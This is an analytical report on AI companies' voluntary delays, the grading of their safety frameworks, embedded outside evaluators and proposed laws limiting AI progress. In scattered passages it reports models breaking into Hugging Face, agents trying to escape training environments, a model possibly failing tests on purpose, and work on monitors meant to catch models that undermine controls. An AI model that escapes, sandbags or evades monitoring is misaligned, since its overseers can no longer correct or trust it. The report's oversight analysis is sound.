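Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several kinds of restraint in one essay on 30 November. They differ in what they hold back and for how long, and news reports conflated some of them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the six-week delay applies to a model's public release and its use by employees. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it applies to pretraining.

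| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers are not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tests the model and strengthens controls | More testing, monitoring and control |
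| Use of each new frontier model to help improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement |

The pretraining delay acts earliest, before there is a model that could escape from a test or have its weights stolen. Amodei said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company would use the time to tighten security around the weights and improve the model's alignment.

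This decision was an executive judgement. If reports about its stock-market filing are right, Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold for AI research by then, but Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic was delaying training so that they could catch up. Under the old promise, the state of the safeguards would have determined when training could begin, whereas now Anthropic's management decides.

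The hold on general releases is the closest of the four to an if-then commitment. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard it thinks more capable models require, so it delayed some launches until it could improve the classifiers. But Anthropic both set the standard and measured the classifiers against it, and in his account of the hold, Amodei doesn't name the models or give a score that the classifiers have to reach.

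Amodei briefly describes how Anthropic limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He doesn't tie this delay to a threshold or an incident. It appears to be a stronger version of the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview in February. That check missed the model's most concerning behaviour, so allowing more time for testing is a sensible correction. Of the three delays to particular models, this one could affect research soonest, because staff would otherwise have started using the model straight away.

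The 14-day wait is a general practice rather than a decision about one model. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff appear to remain free to use it for safety research, which seems right because the wait is meant to give that research time to catch up. The trigger is loose because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

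Outsiders would find most of this hard to check. Amodei, for example, is the only source for the planned start of pretraining in November. But Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture much the same access to its models as an employee has, and they could in principle see when a training run starts or whether researchers use a new model too early.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves could slow capability research for longer than any of the dated delays, since the reassigned staff will still be doing other work when pretraining starts in January.

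### What six weeks and 14 days amount to

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a capability doubles every three months. It would normally grow by about 40 percent over six weeks, about 11 percent over 14 days, and about 9 percent over the 11 days of OpenAI's September pause. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would then have about 70 percent of the capability it would otherwise have had.

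These figures overstate how much the delays slowed progress, because no company stopped all its work. While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and its training methods, and can use the computing power set aside for the new model for other work. The new model may then start training six weeks late but learn faster, and be released less than six weeks late.

The 14-day wait delays research even less, because Anthropic's researchers keep using the current model. If, for example, they work 1.8 times as fast with that model as they would without AI, and would work twice as fast with the new one, then in 14 days they finish what would have taken 12.6 days with the new model. They lose 1.4 days. With a 90-day wait, the longest in the range of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, they would lose only nine days.

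If the new model would instead double their speed, a 14-day wait sets them back seven days. So the wait slows research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when the company has the most reason to test it first. The wait is probably useful more because it gives time for testing than because it slows research.

The doubling time is also uncertain. Three months is an illustration, and different abilities improve at different speeds. If capability doubled every seven months, as METR found time horizons did between 2019 and 2024, it would grow only about 16 percent in six weeks. Doubling a test score also doesn't necessarily double the danger, and a delay at one company doesn't slow the others.

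Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, it would lose half its lead in a full six-week standstill. That would be a real competitive sacrifice, but whether six weeks is long enough depends on how much security and alignment work Anthropic can finish by January. The company has not published a list of what it must finish before pretraining begins.

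The length of a gap between models is weak evidence of its cause. Google DeepMind's gap between large models before Gemini 4 Argon was about five times as long as Anthropic's delay, but a gap like that can come from disappointing training results, a server shortage or a decision to concentrate on smaller models. A company that delays a model for one of these reasons goes ahead when the scores improve or the servers arrive, even if its safeguards haven't changed. A safety delay should end with at least one safeguard better than it was at the start. By OpenAI's own account, its September pause meets that standard. Anthropic's pretraining delay can't be judged until January.

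### Investors and critics

Anthropic's shares rose after news of the delay, opening about 7 percent higher on 30 November and closing up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise can't be put down to the delay alone. It still weakens the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a voluntary pause. But investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost little, and they might react quite differently to one of six months.

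Anthropic had been under pressure from the other side. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. All of this happened before the November announcement, so it was the background to Amodei's choice of the four measures, not a response to them.

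An obvious criticism is that the measures are short. Nolan points out that Anthropic's 14-day trial is far shorter than the waiting period Amodei wants in law. Amodei could answer that a company waiting 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that don't wait, while a law would bind everyone. But with the invented figures above, Anthropic would lose only nine days of research by waiting 90 days. If the real figures are similar, it could wait much longer than two weeks without falling far behind. If new models speed up research much more than that, a longer wait would set the company back further, but the case for one would also be stronger.

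A pause of fixed length isn't necessarily better than a short one. Eleven days may be enough to fix a particular problem, and six months may achieve nothing if nobody works on it. It matters more that each company judges its own pauses. The company decides when it has a problem, what would fix it and when it has been fixed, and every extra week costs the company money. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgement itself too.

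Acting alone still has some merit. Amodei's theory is that when one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers push others to copy it. A short delay that rivals match could do more than a long one they ignore. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

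Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, summarises the proposal as two principles: limits that evolve over time, and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progress goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. He considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the second principle would apply to progress itself, where most company rules have been weakest, and not only to release. But an evolving limit restrains nobody unless someone other than the developer can say what it currently is, and "sufficient" has the same weakness here as in OpenAI's framework.

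The September pause suggests how a company could make such a condition more precise. OpenAI already had agents trying to break out of its training environments. Before the next pause, it could publish how long those agents must fail to break out before training resumes. It could also let METR or Redwood run the exercise. OpenAI would still decide when to pause, but it would no longer decide alone when training could resume.

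## Whether companies have followed their own frameworks: outside assessments and disputed releases

Outsiders had little say in the decisions about Mythos Preview, Astra or the autumn pauses. They have mostly had to judge companies by their published frameworks, which several groups have now graded. A grade may not distinguish between how much a framework requires of the company, whether the company complied, and whether complying changed a release. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, or violate a strict one and still release a safe model.

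### Scoring the text

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. It covers the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. Each framework receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

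| Framework | Finding risks | Setting acceptable risk | Reducing risk | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
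| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies any competitor's best provision on each criterion. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where an AI company could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. On acceptable risk, even the hypothetical company would score only 39 percent, probably because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

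No framework states acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say whether it would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm or only one in a million. Nine of the twelve companies score zero on looking for kinds of risk they haven't already listed, and the other three score at most 10 percent. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6 percent. All twelve score zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

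SaferAI acknowledges limits in its method, which checks whether a commitment is present. A company could therefore score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. The scores also involve judgement. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one of them from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to the total, so two or three such judgements could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. G42 does have a formal risk committee and a commitment to annual outside audits, but the ranking would be more convincing from an assessor that had not worked on the framework.

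Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's top score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the promise to pause, and Meta has since replaced the text that SaferAI graded.

The Future of Life Institute gave newer grades in July 2026, based on evidence up to 3 June. Its seven reviewers used 37 indicators to assess what companies did as well as what they wrote. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without a framework each got a D− or an F. No company got an overall grade above C+.

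The two rankings are similar, but this confirms less than it seems to, because the institute took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute publishes only their average grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice. The institute also says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Its grades are therefore a reasonable guide to what companies promise and disclose, but a poor guide to whether they kept their promises.

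### Grok 4 and the promises that are hard to break

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI uses this as its example of a company that didn't follow through. The framework published in February was a draft with specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. In August xAI published the final version, without those thresholds.

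xAI weakened other promises at the same time. In February it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give vetted teams unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may do so.

xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, and it removed the thresholds about a month after releasing a model that had passed them. The changes might still be defensible, because a draft isn't a final commitment and a company may learn from testing a real model that it set its thresholds badly. SaferAI accepts that some revisions reflect this kind of learning. There is no public sign that either version of the framework affected when Grok 4 came out or who could use it.

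xAI's framework does have some good parts. It sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, more than any other company publishes, and it puts a number on catastrophic misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage). It is much vaguer about what xAI would do in response, hence the 5 percent for reducing risk. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the institute's index, and for the first time it didn't return the survey.

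In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework, keeping some commitments but wording them more vaguely, which makes them harder to break. The previous version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer ask whether a particular council met.

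A list of violations is of little use unless it also records how precise each promise was. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, which was a violation only because its policy specified an interval. If the policy had promised only to test "regularly", the same delay would not have violated it. A company with no recorded violations may therefore be careful, or its framework may be vague.

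The dispute over OpenAI's outside testing is less clear-cut. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-deployment evaluations of early snapshots since GPT-4. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it wrote that outside assessors had received early snapshots of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. But in 2026 the institute's reviewers reported that OpenAI had answered that external testing ended only "after some period of broad internal use".

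Both accounts can be true, because a test can come before the public launch but after staff have started using the model. That timing doesn't seem to breach OpenAI's framework, because the framework leaves most outside testing to the company's discretion. In effect, the institute is arguing that OpenAI should have promised more. GPT-6 Astra raised a clearer question of compliance, because the framework called for a Critical standard and OpenAI never published a general one.

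Outside assessments are also weaker when the company must approve what is published. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June with unusually good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw chain of thought. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post describing the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still can't know whether the approval process changed anything, which is why the twelve zeros for non-interference matter.

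### Meta's framework and weights that nobody can recall

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack on popular software that causes mass casualties, and works back to the abilities a model would need. It covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

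The change log, which SaferAI wants every company to provide, shows that Meta made its rules stricter in one way and looser in another. A model used to reach the higher tiers only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it generally only has to "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should fall into those tiers. But the rule for a critical-risk model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the rule for a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases, Meta may go ahead once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

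Some of Meta's tests are unusually specific. A model stays at moderate cyber risk if it solves fewer than 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. This limit is stricter than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on 13 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87^10). If a model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete.

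Meta gives an example of a safeguard threshold for biological weapons, something SaferAI had found in none of the twelve frameworks. The model must respond safely to at least 80 percent of dangerous requests, and to at least 40 percent when the requests use typical attacks on its safeguards. The second figure is low, since it would let up to 60 percent of those requests through. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them where the risk is greater. Readers can still compare a published result with them, which was not possible for OpenAI's Astra results.

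Meta distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from use by its own staff to an open release, in which anyone can download the model's weights. Once weights are released openly, as GPT-2's were, nobody can take them back or stop users from removing the model's safeguards.

Meta accounts for some of this in its testing. Before an open release, it assumes that attackers can modify the model through further training, so it trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most the model could do. It also promises to update its published risk assessment if it opens a model that it first released in closed form. Releasing a model in closed form first is sensible because it gives Meta some evidence about misuse while it can still withdraw the model.

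The framework's design seems weakest, though, in applying the same risk tiers to open and closed models. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans can make a dangerous closed model acceptable, but Meta can't enforce them once someone has downloaded an open one. If a model is still dangerous after Meta's own training on dangerous subjects, it's hard to see which safeguard could bring an open release down to moderate risk. The framework should say plainly that Meta won't release such a model openly, but it doesn't.

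Meta also tests a model with the tools available in the "current ecosystem", but open weights stay in circulation as tools improve. Suppose a model reaches 70 percent of a dangerous level when Meta tests it, and better tools raise what people can do with it by 15 percent a year. It would pass the dangerous level after about two and a half years, by which time a company could have retired a closed model. An open release therefore needs a safety margin to allow for better tools, and Meta specifies none.

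Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the testing, helps assign the risk tier and approves deployment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that the board has no stated power over these decisions. They also criticized Meta for not disclosing thresholds, which is only partly fair given the numbers above. Meta promises to publish its risk assessment "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so it would be difficult to call a late report a violation.

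### What stays inside the company

Outsiders know least about models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Meta sends its reports on internal use to "relevant authorities", as appropriate, not to the public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts also omit details, such as when OpenAI's staff began using Astra.

Because planned release dates are private, outsiders also can't tell whether a company cut its testing short to meet one. If a company planned eight weeks of testing and allowed three, its system card could list every required test without showing that the time had been cut.

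Overruled objections are harder still to find. OpenAI's leaders can go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, they have done so. Employees are the likeliest source, but the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it graded, had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can stop former staff from criticising the company in public. (Meta says it is developing a protocol for reporting breaches of its framework, with protection from retaliation.)

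### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for using them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all internal uses of its models or how its staff respond to an alarm.

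Outside evaluators' access had been growing before then. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw unredacted internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies went further and called for embedding outside evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. Payment is a current concern because the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers.

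Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't make all the relevant evidence public because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoning.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. The terms of two of the projects are public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will look for models that try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception,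 manipulation and reward hacking.

| Evaluator and company | Length | What it examines | Result by early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | How far AI has sped up research | Progress probably about twice as fast as before |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Pilot earlier in 2026 | Weaknesses in internal systems | Several found; fixes not verified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Undermining of controls in training, tests and internal use | None yet |
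| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Quality of internal alignment tests | None yet |

No reader of a system card could have found what the two completed projects did.

OpenAI's new pilot is more disputed. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and suspects that OpenAI cited the accord because it was retreating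 from Altman's stronger promise.

Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers will be able to see what it could not examine. It had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

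The current projects are least likely to test that last condition. OpenAI asked its four evaluators to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but an evaluator could report on all three without learning whether a safety finding had ever changed a launch date. Finding out would require someone to record the planned release date and the required tests before testing starts, then compare them with what happened and note any objection that management overruled. METR's access at Anthropic may already be wide enough for this. Anthropic could let METR publish the comparison a few months after each launch, when the dates are no longer commercially sensitive.

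## Turning company frameworks into legal duties, and proposals to limit the pace by law

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let evaluators work inside the companies, and no law requires them to continue. The law has begun to cover other parts of the frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to investigate and fine developers. Neither California's rules nor the EU's limit how fast a company may improve its models, but in the autumn of 2026 Amodei and several others proposed laws that would.

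### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on large developers. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the cut-off for large developers as $500 million in annual revenue.

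Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and implement a framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework has to explain how the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of models. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the one in OpenAI's framework.

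Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would have to qualify under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

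Two further duties cover matters that outsiders otherwise can't see. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explains that large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The public doesn't get these summaries. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

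Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which the law caps at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet affected any release.

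### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

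That chapter follows the companies' own frameworks closely. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines tiers by what a model can do, and explains which safeguards each tier needs and when it would accept the remaining risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what its models have reached. Before the signatory puts a model on the European market, it sends a report on why the risk is acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

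Each company sets its own tiers, so two companies can sign the same code and set different thresholds. But the AI Office doesn't have to accept a company's tiers, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act itself. California has no equivalent power to decide that a framework is too weak.

The Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to correct a problem, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

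So far the Office has used the mildest of these tools. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 2 December, those requests were still his main evidence of active enforcement, which suggests that the Office had not yet fined anyone. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the Office to be more active and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

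| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
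| Can an authority stop a release? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

The European power applies to what a company offers in Europe, so it would do little about a model that a company in San Francisco keeps for its own research. That kind of use affects the pace of AI progress most.

### A duty to follow a text that the company can rewrite

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons immediately. Meta loosened its rule for high-risk models in April under the same law.

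SB 53 therefore makes a company's promise binding until the company replaces it. This has some value, because a company that finds a rule awkward in the week before a launch must either comply or change the rule and defend the change in public. But the 30-day deadline for publishing changes weakens this constraint. Read literally, it would let a company change a rule, release the model and publish the change four weeks later.

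The law also gives companies a new reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company can now be penalized for testing late, but only if its framework sets a deadline. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, since a company can't change its past test results by rewriting its policy.

A legislature could fix much of this without writing the thresholds itself. It could require a company to publish any weaker rule some months before relying on it, so that the company could not loosen a threshold for a model it had already trained.

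### Amodei's plan, from September to November

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei asked for more than transparency, calling for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By September he also wanted to slow development. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

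Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on alignment.

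The September plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

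In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the essay (Parekh, 2026), describes what each principle would involve.

| Principle | What a law would require | What SB 53 requires now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use | A report at release, and periodic summaries on internal use |
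| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block a release or a training run | The company's own tests, and a statement of how far outsiders took part |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Nothing |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to improve later ones | Nothing |
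| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Whatever the company's own framework requires |

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency could stop a training run because a model was too capable for its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic has an interest in this after the order that took Fable 5 offline.

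### Limits on computing power, or pauses until safeguards catch up

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow progress: limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making their models safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows all companies regardless of how careful they are.

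An inspector can check a computing limit without deciding how dangerous a model is, because chips and electricity are easier to measure than risk. But a limit set as a share of the company's total computing may slow progress less than it appears to. Suppose a company spends 60 percent of its computing on research, the law cuts this to 30 percent, and the company's total computing triples every year. Its research computing returns to the old level in under eight months and keeps tripling every year. The company stays about eight months behind where it would have been, but the permitted share would have to keep falling to slow the growth rate permanently.

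A threshold tied to safeguards avoids this problem because it can hold a model back for as long as the safeguards are missing. Its weakness is that someone has to measure both the capability and the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI doubts that it could catch Astra deliberately failing a test. A public agency would face the same uncertainty, so the law would have to assign the burden of proof. Most uncertain cases will go ahead if the agency must show that a model is dangerous, but most will wait if the company must show that it is safe.

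The 60 to 90 day wait requires less judgement, but by itself it would delay research only slightly. Under the invented figures used earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would delay research by only nine days. Four such models a year would bring the delay to 36 days a year, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei says would matter. If each new model instead doubled the researchers' speed, four waits would delay research by 180 days a year. The wait would therefore mostly guard against a sudden acceleration, and the rest of the delay would have to come from the thresholds.

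If the wait applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

On 8 December, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which takes the approach that Amodei now likes less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. It would cap the share of computing that the largest developers may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would also impose a waiting period during which a developer could train and test a new model, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research. The period would start from the last change to the model's weights, so developers could not avoid it by changing a model in small steps, because each step would restart it.

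The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors and want a much longer slowdown, think the bill could slow AI development meaningfully. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that the state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, helped introduce a bill with "speed limits" of this kind.

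Using both methods would make sense. Thresholds are based on how dangerous a model is, but they fail when the tests fail. A cap or a fixed wait is cruder, but it still works when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is.

### Promises, requests and orders

Altman and Brockman's essay, published hours after Amodei's on 30 November, also ties further progress to proof that safeguards are sufficient. The two proposals differ mainly in who would enforce the limits. Parekh notes that the OpenAI essay names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. It relies on companies to hold one another to the limits, whereas an agency could enforce Amodei's version.

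The US government has so far preferred promises too. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three.

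The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text mentions that laws may follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

Basu also cites a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to prevent this kind of failure. Whether they would depends on who sits on the board committee and what it can stop, and the accord lets the company decide both.

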